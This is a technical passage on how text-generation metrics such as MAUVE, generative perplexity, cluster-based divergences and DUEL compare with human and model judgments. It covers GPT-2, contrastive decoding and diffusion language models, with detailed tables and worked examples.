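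The human collection consisted of the real continuations of the same prompts. The embeddings came from GPT-2 Large and were grouped into 500 clusters, with the scaling constant c set to 5. Later papers used these settings as defaults.

For GPT-2 XL on web text, the scores came out as follows. Token-level JS and ε-perplexity have no value for the adversarial decoder.

| Score | Greedy | Ancestral | Nucleus | Adversarial |
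|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE (higher is better) | .016 | .882 | .940 | .057 |
| Generative perplexity, distance from human text | 11.3 | 19.3 | 1.5 | .05 |
| Token-level JS (lower is better) | .35 | .37 | .36 | n/a |
| ε-perplexity (lower is better) | 497 | 11.4 | 13.7 | n/a |

Only MAUVE ranks the decoding rules in the expected order, with greedy worst, ancestral next and nucleus best. By generative perplexity, the gibberish is closer to human writing than any other generated text in the table, and the repetitive greedy text is closer than the ancestral text.

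The greedy result depends on the scale, though. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so text that is too predictable is never more than 11.6 from the human value, while text that is too unpredictable can be any distance from it. If we take logarithms first, which turns perplexity back into cross-entropy, ancestral text is .93 from human text and greedy text is 2.29 from it, which is the expected order. The adversarial decoder scores closest to human text on either scale, so it is the stronger objection to generative perplexity.

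Token-level JS gives greedy decoding the best score. Greedy decoding puts all its probability on one token, so the divergence at each position is 0 if the person wrote that token and ln 2, or .693, if not. The average is .35, about half of .693, which means that GPT-2 XL's top guess was right about half the time. But the model made each guess from a human-written context, so it could not fall into a repetitive loop of its own text. ε-perplexity does give greedy decoding a poor score, but it ranks nucleus sampling behind ancestral sampling, because every human token outside the nucleus raises the perplexity sharply.

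MAUVE also rose with model size. With nucleus sampling it was .878 for Small, .915 for Medium, .936 for Large and .940 for XL. The difference between Large and XL is within the noise, since the XL score had a standard deviation of .006 over five runs. Token-level JS ranked the models in the same order, falling from .41 to .36. Generative perplexity ranked Large ahead of XL, at distances of .9 and 1.5. The perplexities were computed with GPT-2 Large itself, which may have favoured its own text. Kornhardt and colleagues also found Large ahead of XL when they used GPT-2 Large to compute the perplexity of unprompted text.

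The design favours nucleus sampling because Pillutla and colleagues tried four values of p and reported the one with the highest MAUVE, but ran ancestral sampling only once. One of the four values was .99, which is almost ancestral sampling. Picking the best of four noisy runs can't explain nucleus sampling's advantage of .058 with the XL model, but it could explain some of the smaller gaps elsewhere. With the largest Grover model on news, the best nucleus setting scored .813 and ancestral sampling .808. With the middle-sized Grover, ancestral sampling won, .794 to .750. On stories, ancestral sampling scored .905, and nucleus sampling ranged from .887 to .920 depending on p. Greedy decoding scored .005 in both domains for every model. MAUVE therefore separates repetitive text from normal prose in every domain, but nucleus sampling clearly beats ancestral sampling mostly with GPT-2 on web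 text.

In the length test, Pillutla and colleagues cut the web texts and their human counterparts at various lengths and recomputed the scores. GPT-2 tends to wander off topic as it goes on, so the scores should get worse with length. MAUVE fell steadily at every model size, as expected. Generative perplexity moved up and down for the small and large models. The sparsemax score, another replacement for test-set perplexity, stayed constant because it doesn't depend on the generated texts. The Fréchet distance, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each set of embeddings and measures the distance between the two distributions, indicated that the text got better with length. The expectation that quality would fall came from earlier research, and nobody asked readers to rate the same texts at different lengths.

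### What readers preferred

For the human study, Pillutla and colleagues compared continuations from the four sizes of GPT-2, each with ancestral and with nucleus sampling, and continuations written by people. These nine settings form 36 pairs, and the team collected 90 ratings per pair, 3,240 in all, from 214 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. For each rating, a worker saw a prompt and two continuations of at most 256 tokens, and chose which was more interesting, which made more sense, and which was more likely to come from a person.

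A Bradley-Terry model turns such pairwise choices into one score per setting, much as chess ratings turn games into rankings. It assumes that the chance of setting i beating setting j depends only on the difference between their scores:

Pr(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wᵢ − wⱼ)/100))

The fitting procedure finds the scores w that make the observed choices most likely. On the question of which text was more likely to be human, real human text scored 47.25. The eight machine settings scored as follows, in the readers' order:

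| Setting | Readers' score | MAUVE | Generative perplexity (human text: 12.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, nucleus | 15.66 | .940 | 14.1 |
| Large, nucleus | 12.55 | .936 | 13.5 |
| XL, ancestral | 8.97 | .882 | 31.9 |
| Medium, nucleus | −3.43 | .915 | 21.1 |
| Large, ancestral | −6.93 | .845 | 30.1 |
| Small, nucleus | −15.78 | .878 | 23.8 |
| Small, ancestral | −27.52 | .589 | 101.9 |
| Medium, ancestral | −30.77 | .373 | 129.3 |

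The readers' preferences were mild. The formula implies that they prefer human text to the best setting 58 per cent of the time and to the worst setting only 69 per cent of the time. The two lowest settings are nearly tied (51 to 49), although their MAUVE scores are far apart. Pillutla and colleagues emphasised that MAUVE, like the readers, ranked the medium model below the small one here, although larger models are usually better. They wrote in 2021 that no other automatic score they surveyed did so, but generative perplexity did too, as the table shows and their later journal paper acknowledges.

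To compare MAUVE with the readers, they used the Spearman rank correlation, which ignores the sizes of the scores and looks only at the order. For eight settings it is

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 84

where d is the difference between a setting's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. MAUVE reached .952 for human-like, .810 for interesting and .857 for sensible. Generative perplexity reached .810, .643 and .738.

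The rank correlation of .952 reflects two pairs of neighbouring settings that MAUVE and the human readers order differently. MAUVE puts medium nucleus above XL ancestral, and small nucleus above large ancestral, so the sum of squared rank differences (Σd²) is 4. In both pairs, MAUVE ranks the smaller model with nucleus sampling higher than the readers do. Later studies found larger disagreements between MAUVE and human readers.

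These correlations are weak support for a general claim about machine text because they rest on eight settings of one model family, which differ only in size and in whether the decoding rule cuts off the tail. Almost any score that reflects those two properties will do well. The Zipf coefficient, which describes how quickly word frequencies fall from the most common word to the rarest, reached .833 on the human-like question, ahead of generative perplexity, even though shuffling all the words in every text would not change it.

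Pillutla and colleagues had no human ratings for news and stories, so they trained classifiers to tell machine text from human text and used the classifiers' accuracy instead. The harder a system's texts were to detect, the higher its MAUVE tended to be, with rank correlations of .956 for news and .893 for stories. On stories, Self-BLEU, which measures how much the generated texts overlap with each other, did nearly as well, with a correlation of .857.

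### The same ratings in 2023 and 2026

*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, the longer paper published in a journal in 2023, reports lower correlations for the same study: .857 for human-like, .714 for interesting and .762 for sensible. The human judgments were unchanged, but Pillutla and colleagues used a stricter statistic, the worst-case rank correlation. To compute it, they shift each setting's mean score up or down by one standard deviation, measured over five runs, try all 256 combinations for the eight settings, and report the lowest correlation.

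They had also started smoothing the histograms, which raised the scores a little without changing their order. After smoothing, XL ancestral scored .908 and small nucleus .906, both with a standard deviation of .005, so their order can reverse. The order of XL nucleus (.955) and large nucleus (.952) can reverse too. If both pairs swap, Σd² rises from 4 to 12 and the correlation falls from .952 to .857, so the drop comes from pairs that MAUVE could not reliably rank.

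In October 2026 Kornhardt and colleagues recomputed the scores on new texts because the original continuations were no longer fully available. The public archive held only samples from the small and large models, with prompts of 10 tokens instead of 35. For each of the eight settings, they generated five sets of 5,000 continuations, each up to 1,024 tokens long. They removed the prompts before scoring, whereas the 2021 study had counted the prompt as part of each text. Following the analysis code released with the original study, they dropped every rating that a worker had finished in 25 seconds or less. That left 1,698 of the 3,240 ratings, or about 47 per pair, which is few for preferences this mild.

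With GPT-2 Large embeddings, MAUVE's worst-case correlations with the readers' ratings were .857, .714 and .762, exactly the 2023 figures. The exact match is less surprising than it looks, because correlations over eight ranks can only change in steps of .024, but it does show that the result holds on a new set of texts. At 256 tokens, the longest length the readers had seen, the correlations were .881, .643 and .833. Kornhardt and colleagues propose an alternative score, SOL, which agreed with the readers somewhat better in most of their comparisons. All of these results use the same 2021 ratings, so they don't retest the human half of the study.

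### Other divergences and other embeddings

The 2023 paper also tested which parts of MAUVE matter. Pillutla and colleagues kept the clusters but replaced the area under the curve with other ways of comparing two histograms, including JS and total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. Every alternative had a rank correlation of at least .99 with MAUVE across the systems, and nearly all had the same worst-case agreement with readers, .857, .714 and .762.

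The exception was a score that averages the two softened errors over every mixture of P and Q. It reached .929, .738 and .833 because its scores for GPT-2 XL with ancestral sampling and GPT-2 small with nucleus sampling differed by more than the noise. One pair of settings is thin evidence for preferring the averaged score. Researchers later disagreed about whether MAUVE's success came from the clusters or the divergence.

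Optimal transport, a different type of measure, did less well. It computes the least total distance needed to move one set of embeddings onto the other. When Pillutla and colleagues applied it directly to the embeddings, it scored longer texts as closer to human writing, as the Fréchet distance had. It showed the expected trend when they clustered the embeddings first.

GPT-2 embeddings might favour GPT-2's own texts, so the MAUVE paper scored news texts from Grover and GPT-2 with embeddings from each model. Both sets of embeddings put Grover closer to real news, and the two rankings had a correlation of .971. On web text, embeddings from RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in blanked-out words, gave a ranking with a correlation of .962 to the one from the usual GPT-2 embeddings. These two rankings differed in places. For example, the GPT-2 embeddings scored the medium GPT-2 model below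 the small one under ancestral sampling, but the RoBERTa embeddings did not.

MAUVE did better with embeddings from GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of context, than with embeddings from GPT-2 Large. Averaging the GloVe numbers for all the words in a text produced worst-case correlations of .928, .738 and .833 with the readers' judgments. But an average ignores word order, so MAUVE with GloVe embeddings, unlike MAUVE with GPT-2 embeddings, can't distinguish a text from the same words in random order. This result and the Zipf coefficient's good performance suggest that the eight settings differ a good deal in which words they use, and that the human study can't distinguish a measure that detects incoherence from one that only detects unusual vocabulary.

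Some kind of learned representation seemed necessary. When Pillutla and colleagues compared texts by the three-token sequences they share, the correlation with readers' answers to the human-like question was only .500. The smaller sample may partly explain this, since the slower computation limited them to 800 texts instead of 5,000. They also computed MAUVE without embeddings or clusters, directly from the models' own probabilities, with GPT-2 XL standing in for the human distribution. This version rated ancestral sampling above nucleus sampling, and its correlation with the readers was .371.

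## Keeping MAUVE's clusters and changing the divergence

MAUVE sorts texts into clusters and compares the cluster shares by the area under a curve instead of by KL or JS. Either choice could explain why it agreed with readers about GPT-2's text. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell investigated which one did in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generation Evaluation* (ICLR 2023). They concluded that MAUVE was "right for the wrong reasons", because the agreement came from the clusters and the new divergence was unnecessary.

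### Estimating a divergence with and without clusters

Pimentel and colleagues call a complete text a string. A divergence over strings needs the probability of each text under P, which nobody knows. Forward KL partly escapes the problem. For n human texts x₁ to xₙ,

KL(P||Q) ≈ −(1/n) · Σ ln Q(xⱼ) − H(P)

The unknown H(P) drops out of any ranking, as it does for perplexity. Backward KL, JS and the MAUVE area all need P(x) itself.

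To fill the gap, they trained a 5-gram model on the human texts, which predicts each word from the four before it using counts of short word sequences. They trained another on each system's generated texts and used it in place of GPT-2's own probabilities, so that errors in the two estimates would partly cancel. This also keeps forward KL finite under nucleus sampling, because a smoothed 5-gram model gives every text some probability. They chose 5-gram models because these work very differently from GPT-2 and so should have different biases. The drawback is that a model that uses only the previous four words can't tell whether one paragraph follows from another.

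Their cluster estimate follows MAUVE's method, with 500 clusters and Laplace smoothing. They represented each text by GPT-2 XL's embedding of its last word and compressed the embeddings, keeping 90 per cent of their variation.

### What the cluster score leaves out

Every text x belongs to exactly one cluster i, so its probability is the cluster's share times its probability among the texts of that cluster: P(x) = P(i) · P(x|i), and likewise for Q. Substituting these into forward KL gives

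KL(P||Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(i) · P(x|i) / (Q(i) · Q(x|i)) )

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the expression splits in two:

KL over strings = Σ P(i) · ln( P(i) / Q(i) ) + Σ P(i) · KL( P(x|i) || Q(x|i) )

The left-hand sum is the KL over clusters. The right-hand sum is the average KL inside each cluster, weighted by the cluster's share of human text. KL is never negative, so the cluster score can never exceed the string score. The two are equal only if the model's distribution over texts matches the human one inside every cluster that contains human text.

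Suppose people send a chatbot requests about code or essays, some terse and some polite. One simulator of these users gets the subjects nearly right but is far too polite. Another has the right tone but asks about essays too often.

| Kind of message | People | Polite simulator | Essay simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, terse | .40 | .05 | .200 |
| Code, polite | .20 | .45 | .100 |
| Essay, terse | .30 | .10 | .525 |
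| Essay, polite | .10 | .40 | .175 |

Say that k-means makes two clusters, one per subject. People's shares are .60 and .40, and the polite simulator's are .50 and .50, so the cluster KL is

.60 · ln(.60/.50) + .40 · ln(.40/.50) = .11 − .09 = .02

Inside the code cluster, two thirds of the human messages are terse, against a tenth of the simulator's, which gives a KL of .93. Inside the essay cluster the terse shares are .75 and .20, and the KL is .70. The full KL is therefore

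.02 + .60 × .93 + .40 × .70 = .86

The cluster score picks up about a fortieth of the difference. If the two clusters had divided the messages by tone instead, it would have picked up most of it:

| Forward KL | All four kinds | Clusters by subject | Clusters by tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite simulator | .86 | .02 | .77 |
| Essay simulator | .19 | .19 | under .01 |

With subject clusters, the polite simulator looks much closer to people than the essay simulator does, although the polite simulator's full KL is more than four times as large. Lower bounds on the scores can therefore rank the simulators differently from the scores themselves. The result depends on which differences the embedding captures, so it matters that Mehri and colleagues embed descriptions of behaviour and leave out the topic.

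Backward KL and JS also can't increase when clusters replace strings. MAUVE computed on clusters is never lower than its true value, because smaller KLs move every point on its curve outwards and so enlarge the area under it. In their journal paper, Pillutla and colleagues describe coarse clustering as biased towards optimism.

They also prove a theorem which, applied to JS, implies that some division of all possible texts into 500 groups gives a score within .003 of the true one. That division groups texts by how much likelier people are than the model to write them, a ratio the researcher doesn't know. K-means instead groups texts by the similarity of their embeddings. Pimentel and colleagues accept the proof but reply that no formula exists for finding such a grouping, so the error may be large in practice.

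### Cluster shares against GPT-2's own probabilities

Pimentel and colleagues compared the probability GPT-2 gave to each text it had generated with the 5-gram model's estimate and with the share of texts in the same cluster. The 5-gram estimates correlated strongly with GPT-2's probabilities at all four model sizes. The cluster shares correlated negatively, so texts in GPT-2's bigger clusters tended to have lower probabilities. The researchers concluded that the KL over clusters is probably a poor estimate of the KL over strings.

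The conclusion is likely correct, but this test is weak evidence for it. Each extra word multiplies a text's probability by another number below 1, so long texts nearly always have lower probabilities than short ones. A few large clusters of long articles could produce the negative correlation on their own, and the 5-gram model's success may also be partly due to length.

KL also depends on the ratio between P and Q, not on either probability alone. Suppose one cluster holds a thousand rare texts and another holds a single common one. If the rare texts' cluster has the higher total probability, the correlation between text and cluster probabilities is negative. The cluster KL would still be exactly right if people and the model used those thousand texts in the same proportions. The decomposition gives a better reason to doubt the cluster KL, because it identifies what the cluster KL leaves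 out.

### Five divergences and the readers' ratings

For the main experiment, Pimentel and colleagues used the same eight GPT-2 settings as MAUVE's human study. Each system continued 5,000 web texts from the first ten words of each text, and the team repeated the process with five random seeds. They reused the 2021 ratings on all three questions, so the readers had judged different texts, which the same systems had written from longer prompts.

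The team computed five divergences, each over strings and over clusters: forward KL, its exponential (which ranks models in the same order as perplexity), backward KL, JS and the MAUVE area. They graded each by the absolute value of its correlation with the ratings across the eight systems. Ignoring the sign is convenient because a good divergence falls as ratings rise, but it would also give a high grade to a score that ranked the systems in reverse order.

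All five divergences correlated better with readers' judgments when computed over clusters, and their scores varied less between seeds. Over clusters, backward KL and JS did slightly better than the MAUVE area. The paper only plots these correlations, but Pillutla and colleagues later published scores for a similar comparison on the same eight settings. The table lists the settings by how human-like readers found them.

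| Setting | MAUVE (higher is closer) | JS (lower is closer) | Total variation (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, nucleus | .955 | .029 | .185 |
| Large, nucleus | .952 | .030 | .187 |
| XL, ancestral | .908 | .044 | .232 |
| Medium, nucleus | .936 | .035 | .205 |
| Large, ancestral | .878 | .052 | .251 |
| Small, nucleus | .906 | .044 | .230 |
| Small, ancestral | .655 | .105 | .363 |
| Medium, ancestral | .446 | .160 | .443 |

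The three columns rank the systems the same way except for XL ancestral and small nucleus. MAUVE can't reliably order that pair, JS ties them, and total variation swaps them. Using JS instead of MAUVE would have led to the same conclusions about these systems.

There is a mathematical reason for this agreement. Write the model's share of cluster i as Q(i) = P(i) + d(i), where d(i) is small compared with P(i). Expanding the logarithms then gives

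KL(P||Q) ≈ KL(Q||P) ≈ ½ · Σ d(i)² / P(i)

JS(P, Q) ≈ ⅛ · Σ d(i)² / P(i)

When the differences are small, the MAUVE area also depends only on that sum, and falls as the sum grows. So the closer a model is to people, the less the choice of divergence matters. The divergences disagree when the differences are large and lopsided, as in the worked example, where forward and backward KL ranked the narrow and the inventive simulator in opposite orders. Eight settings of one model family are unlikely to show such disagreements.

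The MAUVE area has no demonstrated advantage over JS on the same clusters for ranking models of this kind. JS is simpler because it needs no scaling constant or grid of mixtures, but only the two KLs together indicate the type of error. Backward KL and JS did slightly better than MAUVE, but eight systems and one set of ratings are too little evidence to prefer them for accuracy.

### The reply: embeddings, not clusters

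Pillutla and colleagues objected in their journal paper to the credit given to the clusters, replying that "the reality is much more nuanced". They did not defend the area under the curve, and their own comparison of divergences, shown above, supports the finding that using it makes little difference.

When Pimentel and colleagues moved from strings to clusters, they both grouped the texts and replaced a 5-gram model with a neural network's embeddings. To separate the effects of these two changes, Pillutla and colleagues kept the embeddings and dropped the clusters. They used four other methods to estimate how much more likely people were than the model to write each text: counting nearest neighbours, training a classifier, kernel density estimation (which measures how crowded each collection is around the text), and fitting a bell-shaped distribution to each collection's embeddings.

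With the best settings, the rankings from these methods correlated at .95 or higher with the ranking from clusters. Their worst-case correlation with readers' answers to the human-like question was at least .857, the same as for clusters.

Removing the learned embeddings hurt the results far more. When the team compared texts by their shared five-token sequences, allowing gaps, the correlation with readers' judgments fell to .286, although they could run that test on only 200 texts. Using the models' own probabilities had also failed, but the comparison was flawed because it used GPT-2 XL as the stand-in for human writers, which makes ancestral sampling from GPT-2 XL perfect by definition.

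The evidence favours Pillutla and colleagues on this point, but "the best settings" means the ones that turned out to agree best, and the methods without clusters were more sensitive to their settings. The nearest-neighbour and kernel methods worked only after each embedding was compressed from 1,024 numbers to a few dozen or fewer. The bell-shaped fit got much worse with 100 numbers per embedding. The classifier did not reproduce the one surprising result that readers and cluster-based MAUVE shared, that GPT-2 small beats GPT-2 medium under ancestral sampling. For these reasons Pillutla and colleagues still recommend clusters as the default.

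### Which changes to a text the clusters register

Pimentel and colleagues also tested what the clusters are sensitive to. They split 5,000 human web articles in half, kept one half as the reference, and damaged the other half in various ways before comparing the two. They used 2,500 articles by GPT-2 XL as a benchmark.

| Change to the human articles | Effect on the cluster divergences |
|---|---|
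| Remove "a", "an" and "the" | Almost none |
| Swap the first halves of articles with one another | A visible increase |
| Shuffle all the words in each article | A very large increase |
| Remove all stopwords (common words such as "that" and "so") | A very large increase |

The clusters are therefore sensitive to word order, and to some degree to whether the second half of a text continues the first. They are barely sensitive to missing articles. By every cluster divergence, human text with every "the" removed was closer to ordinary human text than GPT-2 XL's output was. Pimentel and colleagues call this arguably undesirable, since removing the words makes the text less fluent. Removing them also had less effect than cutting the texts short.

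Another test measured how well a text's cluster predicts its category. The team labelled each cluster with the most common category among its training texts, then used that label to guess the category of new texts in the cluster. The categories were positive or negative for Yelp reviews, author for HuffPost articles by 46 writers, and topic for posts to 20 internet newsgroups. With enough clusters, the team could predict whether a review was positive even from clusters built on general web text, but they could predict author and topic well only from clusters built on the same kind of articles or posts.

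The embeddings thus contain information about style and subject, but k-means divides texts by whatever varies most in the pool it receives. A cluster histogram of general web pages may miss differences in topic that a histogram of newsgroup posts would catch. The subject and tone clusters above have the same problem, and a researcher can't tell from the score alone how k-means divided the texts.

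Clusters also carry some information about surface statistics. The share of stopwords or punctuation in a text's cluster explained at most about 20 per cent of the variation in the text's own share, and clusters from larger embedding models explained more than those from smaller ones.

### Why a worse estimate might agree better with readers

Pimentel and colleagues conjecture that the bias in the cluster-based estimate of the divergence helps it predict human judgments better than a more faithful estimate does. Modern generators nearly always write grammatical sentences, so surface features no longer separate good systems from bad ones. Clusters mostly leave out those features and capture syntax and coherence, where the systems still differ. But a developer could exploit this insensitivity to surface features to raise the score without improving the text, as the result with missing articles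 suggests.

The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. The string scores were also noisier, and they came from a 5-gram model trained on only 5,000 texts, which can't detect incoherence beyond five words. They may have done badly partly because they were poor estimates. A language model good enough to stand in for the human distribution would make a fairer test, but such a model is likely to resemble the systems under evaluation, as the GPT-2 XL attempt illustrates.

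The readers saw two continuations at a time, so they could not notice that a system never writes certain kinds of text. The exact forward KL over strings penalizes such omissions and is infinite for nucleus sampling, yet readers prefer nucleus sampling to ancestral sampling.

An earlier version of the paper, *Cluster-based Evaluation of Automatically Generated Text* (2022), concluded more mildly that cluster divergences compute something different from string divergences, and proposed using them as measures in their own right. On that view, researchers should justify their clusters by the differences they need to detect. Agreement with readers' judgements is a reasonable justification when choosing a decoding rule for web articles, but a weaker one when building a user simulator, which needs to produce rare and awkward messages even if readers wouldn't notice their absence.

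## Text generators that please MAUVE and not human readers

MAUVE largely matched readers' ranking of eight GPT-2 settings, all of which used random sampling, with or without a cut-off for unlikely words. When researchers tested other decoding rules and other kinds of model, MAUVE scores began to differ from readers' judgments.

### Contrastive search and contrastive decoding

Contrastive search is a decoding rule that penalises repetition. At each step it takes the k most probable next tokens and gives each candidate v a score:

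(1 − α) · p(v) − α · (highest cosine similarity between v and any earlier token)

Here p(v) is the model's probability for the candidate. The similarity compares the model's vectors for tokens in context, so a word closely related to an earlier one also counts as repetition. The rule then chooses the candidate with the highest score.

In the earlier example "She put the kettle on the", the three most probable next words were "stove" (.50), "table" (.20) and "counter" (.14). Suppose the story has already mentioned the stove, and the three words' highest similarities to earlier tokens are .9, .5 and .6. With k = 3 and α = .6, the scores are:

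- stove: .4 × .50 − .6 × .9 = −.34
- table: .4 × .20 − .6 × .5 = −.22
- counter: .4 × .14 − .6 × .6 = −.30

The rule selects "table", although "stove" is more than twice as probable. The procedure is not random, so a given prompt always produces the same text.

Contrastive decoding has a similar name but works differently. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) proposed running a large model and a small one side by side. The method discards tokens that are implausible under the large model, then picks the token whose log-probability under the large model most exceeds its log-probability under the small one.

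Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, compared the two rules on GPT-2 XL, which continued news, Wikipedia and story prompts for up to 256 tokens. These are the MAUVE scores, along with those of some older rules (top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable tokens):

| Decoding rule | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | .922 | .915 | .932 |
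| Nucleus sampling | .895 | .865 | .915 |
| Top-k sampling | .899 | .810 | .875 |
| Contrastive search | .841 | .780 | .847 |
| Greedy decoding | .140 | .049 | .027 |

Su and Xu then hired four native speakers to compare contrastive search with contrastive decoding on 150 prompts. For each prompt, the graders chose the continuation that was more likely to come from a person, considering coherence, fluency and informativeness. They chose contrastive search 68.5 per cent of the time on news, 65 per cent on Wikipedia and 67 per cent on stories. They chose contrastive decoding about 30 per cent of the time, and the rest were ties. Su and Xu concluded that MAUVE does not accurately reflect human preferences.

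The disagreement between MAUVE and human raters is narrower than that conclusion suggests, because it involves only contrastive search. In the earlier human study by Li and colleagues, which Su and Xu cite, raters preferred contrastive decoding to nucleus sampling on all three kinds of text, by at least two to one, and MAUVE also ranks contrastive decoding higher. Su is one of the inventors of contrastive search, so a replication by another group would be useful.

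Length may explain part of the conflict. Su and Xu followed Li and colleagues in computing MAUVE on only the first 128 tokens of each text, although the texts ran to as many as 256. Some of the contrastive decoding samples they print break down as they go on, and one, about a North Korean river crossing, ends by repeating the word "company". If the graders read whole texts, they saw repetition that fell partly outside the first 128 tokens.

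Nobody has published forward and backward KL for these systems, so the type of error has to be inferred. Contrastive search chooses each token from only the five or six most probable. People regularly choose less probable words, so its text must leave out much of what they write. This is a coverage error, which a grader comparing two continuations cannot notice. The loops in contrastive decoding are invention errors, which a grader notices immediately, but they make little difference to a cluster histogram if they affect only a modest share of the texts.

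### DoubleExp, a rule that raters disliked

Garces Arias, Rodemann and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Contrastive Search*, changed contrastive search so that k and α vary at each step with the model's uncertainty about the next token. They also tried a variant called DoubleExp, which pushes α towards 0 or 1, so at most steps the rule nearly ignores either repetition or probability. They included it specifically to show that MAUVE and human judgment can disagree.

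Five native English speakers rated 240 pairs of competing continuations for coherence and fluency, with the option of calling a pair similar. The table gives the percentages of votes for contrastive search, for "similar" and for DoubleExp, in that order.

| Texts | MAUVE, contrastive search | MAUVE, DoubleExp | Coherence votes | Fluency votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | .841 | .907 | 56 / 34 / 10 | 32 / 58 / 10 |
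| Wikipedia | .780 | .841 | 34 / 46 / 20 | 29 / 63 / 8 |
| Stories | .847 | .857 | 49 / 31 / 20 | 32 / 58 / 10 |

DoubleExp has a higher MAUVE than contrastive search on all three datasets, but contrastive search got more votes from human raters for both coherence and fluency on all three. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, report the same votes as 66 to 34 on coherence and 59 to 41 on fluency, counting each tie as half a vote for each side. They write that raters consistently rejected DoubleExp. That is fair for coherence, where contrastive search won three times as many outright votes as DoubleExp over the three datasets together, but on fluency the raters' most common answer was that the texts were about the same.

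The MAUVE gaps also need some care because the score changes with text length. Rodemann and colleagues recomputed contrastive search's score after cutting the texts at five lengths, from 64 to 192 tokens. It ranged from .811 to .874 on news, from .697 to .828 on Wikipedia and from .794 to .878 on stories. DoubleExp's lead of .009 on stories is too small to be meaningful given that much variation. DoubleExp's scores on news and Wikipedia are higher than contrastive search's at all five lengths, so those two leads are probably real.

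The MAUVE score changes with text length partly because the sample changes too. The usual procedure cuts longer texts to the chosen length and drops shorter ones. On Wikipedia, this reduced the number of contrastive search texts from 1,296 at 64 tokens to 529 at 192. In the same test, adaptive contrastive search beat ordinary contrastive search in 12 of the 15 combinations of length and dataset and lost in the other three. Researchers who report only one length can therefore unintentionally determine which method scores higher.

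Rodemann and colleagues call MAUVE an "empirical" target because it rewards a model for imitating the texts people happened to write. They argue for "prescriptive" targets, which define good text in advance. Their example is QText, which combines coherence and diversity through a harmonic mean. Diversity is the share of two-, three- and four-word sequences in a text that are not repeats. QText scores contrastive search higher, .897 to .822, and the raters also preferred it.

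Coherence is the average log-probability of the continuation under an outside model, given the prompt, so it equals the negative logarithm of generative perplexity. On news, contrastive search's coherence of −1.39 corresponds to a perplexity of 4.0, and contrastive decoding's −2.16 to 8.7. QText also includes diversity, which penalises loops within a text, but like generative perplexity it does not compare the collection of generated texts with human writing.

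### Diffusion models and the reward for repetition

A diffusion language model turns blanks or random noise into text over many passes, and it can produce the same text by filling the positions in an enormous number of orders. The exact probability of a finished text is therefore usually infeasible to compute, so developers use generative perplexity instead.

Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) get around this in *DUEL* for models that fill in blanks by a fixed rule, such as "fill in the position you are most confident about first". Under such a rule, only one order could have produced a given text, so the method replays that order, inserting the real words in place of the model's choices, and adds up the log-probabilities. Applied to human text, this gives an ordinary test-set perplexity for the model together with its fill-in rule, which ranks systems in the same order as forward KL.

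To see which scores can be used to pick the best rule, they had two models write text under three rules: fill in positions from left to right, start with the most confident position, or start with the position that has the largest gap between its top two candidates. Each rule filled in one, two, four or eight tokens per pass. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, then judged about 500 pairs of texts for each comparison between two rules at the same speed. There was a clear winner in 14 of the 24 comparisons.

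| Clear comparisons ranked as the judge ranked them | BD3-LM (110 million parameters) | LLaDA (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| DUEL perplexity | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| MAUVE | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Generative perplexity | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

Generative perplexity was a poor metric for the small model because left-to-right filling made the model's output repetitive. Left-to-right filling probably suffers most because it fills in several neighbouring words at once, and the model draws each without seeing the others. At eight tokens per pass, one left-to-right sample opened with word salad and then repeated "I" 264 times in a row. Its generative perplexity was 4.76, where lower is better. A sample from the largest-gap rule was garbled but recognisably a news item about a helicopter landing in Warsaw, and it scored 336.1. The judge preferred the Warsaw text, but the loop, a plain invention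 error, had a much better generative perplexity.

Both of MAUVE's misses came from the small model at eight tokens per pass, where MAUVE was .005 for every rule, just above its floor of .004. Such low scores are reasonable in absolute terms, since the judge also gave the texts from all three rules an average of 1 out of 10. But the judge still preferred the other two rules to left-to-right filling about two times in three, and a score stuck at its floor can't reflect that preference. A sample of only 1,000 texts makes the floor easier to reach. DUEL perplexity has no such floor, and its values for the three rules were 240, 165 and 141, with left-to-right filling the worst.

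The large model failed in another way. Continuing a passage about volcanoes, it wrote fluent prose under the largest-gap rule but ended in gibberish. Left-to-right filling produced a rambling but consistent first-person story, which the judge preferred. Generative perplexity favoured the first text (9.8 against 34.1, where lower is better) because it averages over tokens, so the fluent opening outweighed the gibberish. Turok and colleagues also list MAUVE as wrong here (.427 against .398), but MAUVE scores all the texts from each rule together, and over all of them the judge's preference was only 54 to 46, too close to show which rule was better.

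These results rest on a language model's judgments, not those of human readers. DUEL also needs the model's probabilities, and it can't handle rules that choose positions at random or go back and revise. It doesn't account for nucleus sampling either, which Turok and colleagues used to generate the texts for the judge.

### Mode collapse

A generator suffers from mode collapse when it keeps producing the same few texts. Readers can see the loops above within a single text, but they have to compare texts to notice mode collapse. For example, in the earlier test by Kornhardt and colleagues, replacing real web texts with copies of a single text lowered generative perplexity from 14.1 to 8.9.

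Developers often report token entropy alongside generative perplexity as a safeguard. Token entropy measures how varied the words are within each text, averaged over the texts. It stayed within .001 of 5.437 throughout the replacement. Copying a text with a normal vocabulary doesn't change this variety, so token entropy can't detect the copying.

The improvement in perplexity depends on which text the researchers copied. The logarithm of the score is an average over texts of equal length, so when half the collection consists of copies, the score is √(14.1 × 8.9), or 11.2. Once every text is a copy, the score is the perplexity of the copied text. Copying a text harder to predict than the average would have made the score worse. In both cases, the final score measures only how predictable the copied text is, not whether the other 2,999 texts have disappeared.

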